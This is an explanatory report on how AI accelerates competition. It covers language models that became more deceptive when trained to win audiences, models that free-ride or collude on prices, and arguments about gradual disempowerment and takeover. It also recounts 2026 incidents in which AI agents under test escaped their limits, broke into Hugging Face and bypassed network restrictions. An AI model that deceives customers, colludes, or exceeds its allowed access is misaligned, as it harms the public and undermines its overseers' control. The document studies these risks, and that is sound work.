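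The two cases also differ in who bears the losses. Investors who never entered the trading race bear much of its cost, and probably did before the race came down to microseconds. In the hiring simulation, applicants bear most of the loss. In both markets, the business that sets the rules also sells tools for competing. Exchanges sell faster connections, and Freelancer.com includes its writing tool in paid memberships. Because they earn revenue from these races, neither the exchanges nor Freelancer.com can be counted on to end them.

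Trading leaves less time to stop a mistake than hiring does, because no person can step in within a few microseconds. In October 2014, bursts of messages that overloaded computers may have contributed to a flash crash (a sudden, brief price swing) in the market for US government debt. But an ordinary race between traders is over about £2, and an employer who hires the wrong coder can hire another. Neither contest risks an irreversible disaster, so people can learn from their mistakes and correct the rules years later.

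Trading also has regulators who can change those rules, while rival states have no such regulator above them. In June 2014, Mary Jo White, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said it should reconsider its rules if they prevented exchanges from trying designs that relied less on speed. Six years later, every US stock exchange still used continuous trading. The delay cost investors a tiny fraction of each trade, but a delay that long could be fatal in a race towards a dangerous technology.

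## How do AI systems behave when they do the competing?

In the trading and hiring cases, people chose the tactics and machines carried them out quickly. A company can now let a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, choose the tactics too. In experiments, such models have written misleading sales pitches, withheld money from a shared fund, and kept prices high alongside a rival. Their behavior depends heavily on what earns them points and on whether the other players can respond.

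### Models trained to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a company trains a model to win customers, votes or attention. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The training had three steps:

1. The model wrote two messages from the same source, such as a product description.
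2. Twenty simulated people gave their thoughts on both messages and chose one. Another language model played all of them, using a different personal profile for each.
3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the method, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts.

They then had each trained model compete against its original version on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to flag harmful messages. The table gives results for the second version of the training. An untrained model would win 50% of the contests.

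| Task and harm | Model | Contests won | Flagged before training | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

For example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the case's material. After training, the model claimed the case was made of soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. But Llama's social media posts became more popular and less often false, so a model can also win without deceiving more.

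El and Zou's summary pairs two of the experiment's best-known figures, a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different versions of the training. The version that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%. The 14% rise is the change from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches in the table. Their election figures also combine a gain by one model with harms from the other.

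The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased. However, disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. When real people compared pitches from the trained and original Llama models, they preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so its persuasiveness was not limited to simulated customers. But these people only said which pitch made them more likely to buy, whereas a real customer can return a case that turns out not to be silicone. El and Zou accept that such reactions might reduce the harm.

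If every seller trained its model this way, the gains would cancel out. Two equally trained models would each win about half the contests, as before, but customers would read more false claims. The bidding war over houses near a good school works the same way. A simulated audience also judges messages immediately, so a seller could retrain its model many times before the first customer complained. El and Zou trained on each set of messages only once, so they did not measure whether repeated rounds would make the deception worse.

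### Sharing a public good

Other experiments have language models play against each other. In 2024, Piatti and co-authors built GovSim, a simulation in which models draw on a shared resource. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that smaller models in GovSim consistently used up the resource. They studied the reverse problem, in which models pay into a shared fund.

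In the game, seven copies of the same model each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven shared one fund, each token contributed was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the player who gave it. Players could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

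Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | Reasoning | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 |

People contributed 18.3 on average in the experiment that this one copied. The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones, but o3-mini contributed more when set to high reasoning effort. At that setting, its copies still earned less than those of any other model, partly because they spent tokens punishing each other.

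Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found a larger difference in a one-off game with four players, each of whom either contributed everything or kept it. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 20. When they made GPT-4o reason through 15 steps before choosing, its rate fell to 33%. This is better evidence that reasoning matters than the comparison with o1, because the underlying model was the same. In one trial, though, the steps GPT-4o generated ended with ensuring its own self-interest, so reasoning may have lowered cooperation partly by introducing that goal. The pattern also had exceptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 trials with reasoning switched on, and DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, contributed in only 23.

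When Li and Shirado mixed OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o in groups for ten rounds, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions. But all-o1 groups averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. A person who wanted to out-earn the rest of the group would choose o1, but if everyone did so, each would earn less than a fifth of what they would have earned if everyone had chosen GPT-4o.

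By 2026, the gap in cooperation between ordinary and reasoning models had largely closed in one-off games, because newer models of both kinds failed to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four such games and told each to maximise its own points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost never cooperated, and this was true of Gemini with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though it did so in only about a fifth of its choices about a shared fund. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that the gap closed because developers now train even ordinary models on text produced by reasoning models.

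Models cooperate more when they play the same opponent repeatedly, but some cooperate far more than others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the first section's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did.

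The threat of retaliation explains only part of this. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through round nine but never in round ten, the last, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, compared with 10–20% for people in similar games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have cheated in Tewolde and colleagues' one-off games because it was told to maximise points, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

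Cooperation is harder in larger groups. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told models how similar the other players were to them. In a shared-fund game with more than one other player, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time, and Gemma cooperated only when told that the others were 100% similar to it.

### Why greater capability may not bring cooperation

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that making AI more capable will not solve such problems. Developers train and test AI systems on tasks that do not change in response to what the systems do, such as a fixed set of questions. But once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it.

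In one example, three rival AI services make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, restaurants that are full on paper have empty tables, while hundreds of people cannot get one. Each system did its job, and a more capable booking service might only have made more phantom bookings. On this view, cooperation is the process by which a society settles on a good equilibrium instead of a bad one, and no system can achieve it alone.

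Trivedi and colleagues also argue that AI systems adapt faster than the people and institutions around them. An organisation that takes months to change a policy might take days with AI, while new skills, laws and customs take weeks, months or years to develop. If booking services can change tactics every week but a city can change its rules only once a year, the services can change tactics about fifty times before the city can respond. Trivedi and colleagues do not measure the difference in speed, so their argument gives a reason to expect trouble but no estimate of how much.

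Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that competition will remove uncooperative systems, because users will abandon them and regulators will reject them. They reply that selection favours cooperation only if parties meet repeatedly, recognise one another and can punish cheating, and if it acts before too much damage has built up. They think AI often doesn't meet these conditions, since a developer can retrain a system or release it under another name. Another objection is that one well-aligned system would be safer than many interacting ones. They answer that even a single system would have to deal with people and institutions that adapt to it.

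Affonso's results support the claim that capability does not guarantee cooperation, but not the stronger claim that very capable systems are unlikely to cooperate. Anthropic's cheaper models cooperated about 40% of the time and its most capable ones about 70%. Among OpenAI's small models, newer versions cooperated less than older ones. This difference between the companies suggests that how a company trains its models affects cooperation more than how capable they are.

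### When rivals cooperate and customers pay

Cooperation between competitors can also harm customers, as with the two grocers who agree to keep prices high. In 2020, Calvano and co-authors showed that simple pricing programs could learn, without being told to, to charge more than competing firms normally would. The programs used Q-learning, which meant they tried out actions and gradually favoured those that brought the highest reward. Their training was long and costly, and a rival could easily exploit them, so some economists doubted that the result mattered outside the laboratory.

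Language models do not need that extra training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, but did not suggest colluding or mention that its rival was a computer. After each period, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. It also wrote plans for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

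The AI systems that Fish and colleagues tested quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and with one set of instructions their combined profit came close to what a monopolist would earn. Under the study's demand formula, if two products each cost $1 to make, competing firms would charge $1.47 for each, while a monopolist that owned both would charge $1.92. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises profits by 51%, and customers lose about $1.70 for every extra dollar the firms earn.

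When a rival cut or raised its price, the agents tended to do the same. This resembles the retaliation that sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2, a model that nearly always cheated in Tewolde and colleagues' one-off games. The same motive could explain both its failure to contribute to a shared fund and its success in keeping prices high. In both cases, it was told to seek points or profit for itself, but its rival could retaliate only in the pricing game.

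Companies can also collude by dividing markets between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models did this when they decided how much of several products to sell. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study of real firms by Adams and co-authors, which found that markups (the gap between price and cost) grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but a firm could also raise its markup by learning what each customer will pay.

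These experiments complicate the claim that AI makes competition fiercer. Society needs AI systems to cooperate when they share a resource or a danger, and to compete when they sell to the public. An AI system that cooperates more with other AI systems in every setting will not do both.

### What prompts, training and rules change

Fish and colleagues found that small changes in the wording of agents' instructions made a large difference to prices. In one version, they warned agents against actions "which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged agents to consider risky or aggressive options and told them that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. Agents given the first version set much higher prices and more often wrote about avoiding a price war in their plans.

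To test whether these plans affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the game and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose substantially. A regulator could ban instructions to collude, but an ordinary reminder to protect profits may have a similar effect. Better instructions are not a reliable fix either, since the models in El and Zou's experiment became more deceptive even when told to be truthful.

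New training can change a model's behaviour without anyone intending it. In Affonso's tests, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several versions. A company that updates its pricing or negotiating agent may therefore change how it treats rivals without deciding to. If many companies rely on the same model, one update could change how all of them behave at about the same time.

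The rules of the game can matter even more. Tewolde and colleagues added different rules to their one-off games. In some versions, players met the same partner repeatedly, or met new partners whose record they could see. In others, they could let a mediator choose for them according to a published plan, or sign contracts that tied payments to each player's actions. In theory, each of these rules can support full cooperation among selfish players, but everyone could still cheat.

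The researchers also simulated users who kept switching to whichever models earned the most. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means all cheated and 100% means all cooperated.

| Rule added | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners with a visible record | 23–32% | Not calculated |
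| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Competition between models drove out the few that cooperated when there were no added rules, but it drove out those that cheated when the games had repeated play, a mediator or contracts. These results support Trivedi and colleagues' view that selection produces cooperation only under suitable conditions, and they show that fairly simple rules can create those conditions, at least in small games.

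Reputation worked worst. Models were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. That is a concern for online markets, where an AI agent may deal with a different stranger each time. Contracts worked best, but they need someone to enforce them, which rival states often lack. The scores also don't count effects on anyone outside the game.

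## Does faster competition make institutions less dependent on people?

Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have to keep people at least partly satisfied. This gives people influence even where they have no vote. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, competing institutions have a reason to use it instead, and people may lose the influence that came with the work. This could happen at any pace, but a fast change is more dangerous because laws, unions and elections may not adapt before people lose the power to make them adapt.

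### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system tries to take power. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly.
2. They do this partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing runs without human work and thought.
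3. AI offers a more competitive substitute for people, and those who decline to use it lose ground.
4. As institutions need people less, people have less influence over them.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. For example, a company that replaces its workers can spend the savings on lobbying against limits on automation.
6. If economies, states and cultures all drift the same way, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens.

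Every society so far has depended on human work, which makes the dependence easy to overlook. People can buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems kept spreading such an ideology, it could outlive its followers.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Handing decisions to AI isn't enough to meet this definition, and people who do meet it could still be rich. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but steer less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet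 basic needs.

### A state that no longer needs its workers

Suppose a country's workers produce $1,000 billion a year, and the government takes 30% in tax. A school programme costs $10 billion and raises workers' output by 5%, which brings in $15 billion of extra tax. The government gains $5 billion, so it would fund the programme even if it cared nothing for children.

AI then takes over most of the work. Workers now produce $400 billion and AI systems $3,600 billion. At the same tax rate, revenue rises from $300 billion to $1,200 billion, but the school programme brings in only $6 billion. The government can afford the schools more easily, but it now loses money on them. A general strike would now cut off a tenth of its revenue instead of all of it.

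Workers also staff the army and the police. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot badly mistreat the families its soldiers come from, and that soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both limits. Citizens would still have elections, but fewer other ways to put pressure on the government.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison and proposes a tax on AI that could pay for schools and incomes. It urges governments to pass the tax while they still need voters' support. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state gains leverage over people who live on its payments, so solving the economic problem this way makes the political problem worse.

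Oil revenue does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. Protections may therefore survive a change in who pays for the state if people establish them first, so the pace of the change matters.

### Which steps depend on speed

Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental progress in AI is enough to make institutions less dependent on people, so their main argument does not depend on speed or on a sudden jump in what AI can do. A company that can get the same work done by AI at half the price has a reason to switch, whether the price fell over two years or forty.

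| Step | At a slow pace | What a faster pace changes |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions replace people with cheaper AI | Happens | Happens sooner |
| Those who decline lose ground | Happens | They have less time to find another way to compete |
| Institutions need people less | Happens | Happens sooner |
| Laws, unions and elections make up for the lost influence | Possible | Less likely, unless they speed up too |
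| The loss becomes permanent | Avoidable if people act in time | Less time to act |

Suppose workers supply 80% of a state's revenue and can win lasting protections only while they supply at least half. The country votes every four years. If the workers' share falls by 2 points a year, they have 15 years and at least three elections in which to win protections. If it falls by 10 points a year, they have three years and perhaps no election. If elections also came five times as often, workers would have as many as before, so the harm comes from replacement speeding up more than politics does.

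How soon people expect AI to take over a profession also affects whether they invest in the skills for it. If a four-year degree takes ten years of work to repay, it is worthwhile for a student who expects AI to take over the profession in 20 years, but not for one who expects this in ten. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people and companies may stop investing in human skills before AI can replace those skills, which makes replacement more likely.

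Kulveit and colleagues do treat speed as a separate danger in culture. Societies took decades to learn how to deal with spam and online propaganda. If AI can invent and test persuasive ideas much faster, harmful ones may spread before people learn to resist them, even if the AI is only trying to please its audience. Kulveit and colleagues also expect regulators to fall behind and list faster democratic processes among possible remedies.

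### Companies that trade mainly with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch imagined an economy that gradually stops involving people. Companies adopt software that can manage their staff, and companies without it fall behind. Highly automated companies close deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another. Eventually, companies in construction, utilities and manufacturing can supply one another with nearly everything they need. They abandon ordinary banks because waiting for people to handle the money wastes time.

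Critch called this network the "production web". It sells people plenty of cheap goods, so courts find no harm to consumers. By the time people agree that it no longer serves them, they depend on it too much to shut it down. It then uses up farmland, drinking water and other resources that people need but machines don't.

Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and it ended the same way. He concluded that competitive pressure drives the process no matter who carries out each step, and that such processes can arise no matter how fast the participants work. But differences in speed still matter in his story. Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because people are slower, and regulators lose track because the companies outpace them. In another version, banks automate and keep up, while governments demand more detailed reports. Some countries then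 relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries follow or decline. Faster oversight would therefore not be enough if countries still competed by reducing oversight.

A board that wanted to keep pace with its rivals might consult its shareholders less often, leaving its automated chief executive to guess what they wanted. This is one possible reply to the objection that a company loyal to its shareholders would keep paying them however fast it traded.

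It is also unclear how much continuing to serve people would hold an institution back. Suppose two automated companies could each grow 20% a year by reinvesting everything they earn, but one pays 5% of its earnings to people and grows 19%. After 30 years, its rival is only 29% larger. If the companies could triple in size every year, the same 5% would leave the rival nearly three times as large after 30 years. But people's basic needs would not triple each year, so the share of earnings required to meet them would soon be tiny. Competition would therefore starve people only if something else also went wrong, such as a war or the collapse of their property rights.

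### Selection over many generations of AI

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will shape AI systems much as natural selection shapes animals. Selection requires that individuals differ, that each generation resemble the last, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three conditions because companies customise them, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever sells.

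Hendrycks expects selection to favour systems with weaker constraints because they have more options. An AI agent told never to break the law passes up every illegal profit, while one told not to get caught can take some of them. The second agent's owner makes more money, and other companies copy the approach.

Speed matters here because, as Hendrycks notes, selection depends on the number of generations, not on the time that passes. Suppose ruthless systems make up 1% of the total and spread 10% more than careful ones in each generation. They become the majority after 49 generations. That takes about half a century at one generation a year, but less than a year at one a week.

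Inspectors could stop this by removing a little over 9% of the ruthless systems in every generation. If a new generation comes every week but inspectors check only once a year, they have to remove more than 99% at each inspection. If inspections sped up as much as the systems did, they would be as effective as before.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends harm. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often acting selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also applies the word to AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI. Because the definition is so broad, evidence that selfish systems spread may show only that companies buy useful products. It would not show that those products deceive anyone or seek power.

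Selection by customers can also do good. In one of Hendrycks's examples, people abandoned the browser Internet Explorer because it was slow and many websites no longer worked in it. He accepts that being useful helps an AI system spread, but adds that seeming useful does too. Customers can tell whether a browser loads a page, but they may never find out that an adviser misled them. In the simulated markets described earlier, the game's rules determined whether users' choices favoured cooperative models or cheating ones. Competition among suppliers can therefore serve customers if rules or experience expose bad products, but a fast market gives people less time to gain that experience.

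### Would owners and voters stay in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique its author calls rough notes, agrees that people may stop earning wages but doubts that they would all lose economic power. If AI systems own nothing, their earnings go to the people who own them. An owner can let AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits, so competition alone gives no reason to let AI own property. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax most of it and give it to people.

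The critique predicts that power will end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials, and calls this a real risk. It gives a rough guess that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely, provided that AI developers have solved the technical problem of alignment. If most people lose power but the owners keep it, the owners gain at their expense, so the problem is a conflict over who benefits. The clearest case of the societal alignment problem is one where the owners lose control too.

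*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents, argues that politics will protect people because they will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots gain legal personhood and outnumber human voters. People would presumably have to allow that first, so the law is a real obstacle as long as they defend it.

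Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that people can keep legal control after losing real control. Property is secure only while a state enforces it, and people who live entirely on investments can't replace lost savings by working, as workers can. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, for example, though he has almost no say in how the government spends them. The comparison is imperfect because British kings lost much of their power visibly, through civil war and revolution.

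### Would people resist in time?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes forces that worsen the drift toward powerlessness but none that hold it back. He thinks people would notice what was happening, organise against it and perhaps fight over it. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrived. If he is right, people are unlikely to lose power gradually and without resistance, though a violent struggle over AI might not be much better.

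Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens people's ability to resist. Strikers have less leverage when machines can do their jobs, and a government with better surveillance can break up protests sooner. Countries that limit AI may also fall behind those that don't. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since people have more leverage while institutions still need them.

The critique also argues that a gradual process leaves time to study the problem and respond, with help from AI. Truthful AI advisers could warn leaders that they were losing control, and every citizen could have an AI representative in politics. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates. But people would have to want truthful advisers, and the critique describes a future in which they prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. The argument also assumes that AI replaces people slowly enough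 for warnings to lead to action, which is much less plausible if AI speeds up competition but not politics.

### What might show up early

Past automation raised living standards, and the economy created new jobs to replace the old ones. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex work, whereas AI might eventually do that work too. In a simplified model they present, wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete. Rising wages early in automation would therefore fit both their view and their critics' view.

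The share of income that goes to workers may be more informative. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers receive about 60% of US GDP, a share they call remarkably stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. By these figures, the economy still runs mainly on people's work and purchases. Other measures of the US labour share have drifted down since about 2000, long before companies could use language models, so a further fall would not by itself prove that AI was responsible. The effect on people's influence would also depend on who received the income that workers lost, since people would keep more influence if company shares were widely held than if the wealth were concentrated in a few large fortunes.

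People could also keep their income after losing control to AI. For example, a company might keep paying managers who approve whatever its AI recommends. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much popular culture it produces. They present these as measures still to be developed and don't provide a historical record like the one for wages.

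The share of decisions made by AI is also an imperfect measure of how much control people have. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, argues that deferring to AI is not in itself disempowering. Directors may have firm control of a company whose AI makes 90% of its decisions if they can understand and reverse those decisions, but they may lack it when AI makes only half if nobody left at the company could do the work without AI.

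## How have AI companies behaved as their own race sped up?

AI companies use their own systems to write software and run research, so if AI speeds up competition anywhere, it should do so among them. In 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their written safety promises and made them depend on what rivals did. Starting in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, both stopped some of their work without waiting for rivals to do the same.

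### How quickly the lead changes hands

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI systems into one capability index. It counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, with each leader typically staying on top for about seven weeks. Epoch estimates that the top score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores about 24 points higher than its GPT-4, released in March 2023.

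People disagree about whether AI is now speeding up AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic says its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. The company also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make that estimate.

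Epoch's index shows no such jump. The best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, close to the earlier rate, although a change that began in the summer might not show up yet. In a test that Kirgis and colleagues published in July, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Writing code is also only part of research. If it takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project runs only about 1.6 times as fast, because the rest takes as long as before.

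The index measures only capabilities, so it can't show whether safety work has sped up as much. Amodei believes it hasn't, and wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

### Promises that came to depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

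A company in the coordination game would want such a clause, because it prefers to hold back only while others do. If every company had one, a single careless release could lead them all to lower their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to confirm the danger before lowering its safeguards offers some protection against a false alarm. Reserving the right to lower safeguards is also weaker evidence of eroding restraint than actually lowering them would be.

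In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If the typical leader stays ahead for seven weeks, a company rarely has a significant lead, so the exception could apply for most of the race.

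Anthropic acted more cautiously in those months than its new policy required. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise sceptical of the company, reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

The post is harsher about Anthropic's June pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. Such a pledge becomes less likely to take effect with each rival it depends on. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of complying, all five would comply only 33% of the time.

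### What experts expected from the race

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts in that area rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5, tied with two other risks for the highest rating.

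The table gives the average estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 for four of the risks.

| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Some hurricanes have caused financial losses that large, so 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance of mass death. The figures are also averages of opinions, and they can't separate the effects of rivalry and speed because the definition of competitive dynamics combines the two. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often.

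Competitive dynamics has the largest proportional fall in the table. Saeri and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether experts considered some risks easier to reduce or believed that work on them had already begun. The lower figures also assume that companies and governments make the effort. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large.

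### An attack, several pauses and a call to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not promise to slow down themselves, because each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone.

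John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement partly to help establish common knowledge that the industry might need to coordinate. If the companies are in a coordination game, a public statement by rivals' leaders could give them some of the assurance they need. But signing required very little, and an executive who planned to race ahead would also have had good reason to sign.

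That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, stopped its external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

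These pauses were partial. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk, while limiting access to the model's full hacking abilities.

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: the growing role of AI in building AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now that researchers could learn more from current models, he thought an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

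Only one of his three proposed steps was unconditional. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. The other two were coordination among companies in democratic countries and agreements between governments, including authoritarian ones.

The leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access, and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that monitoring and safety checks were worth the cost.

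Altman had sounded less confident in private. The day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that he had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down but he worried competitors would not want to coordinate (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*).

OpenAI soon did more than it had promised. By 25 September, it had said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had more safeguards. In its own report, OpenAI attributed the decision to an agent that had bypassed network restrictions five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Three days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its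 assigned tasks in internal tests.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. It had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

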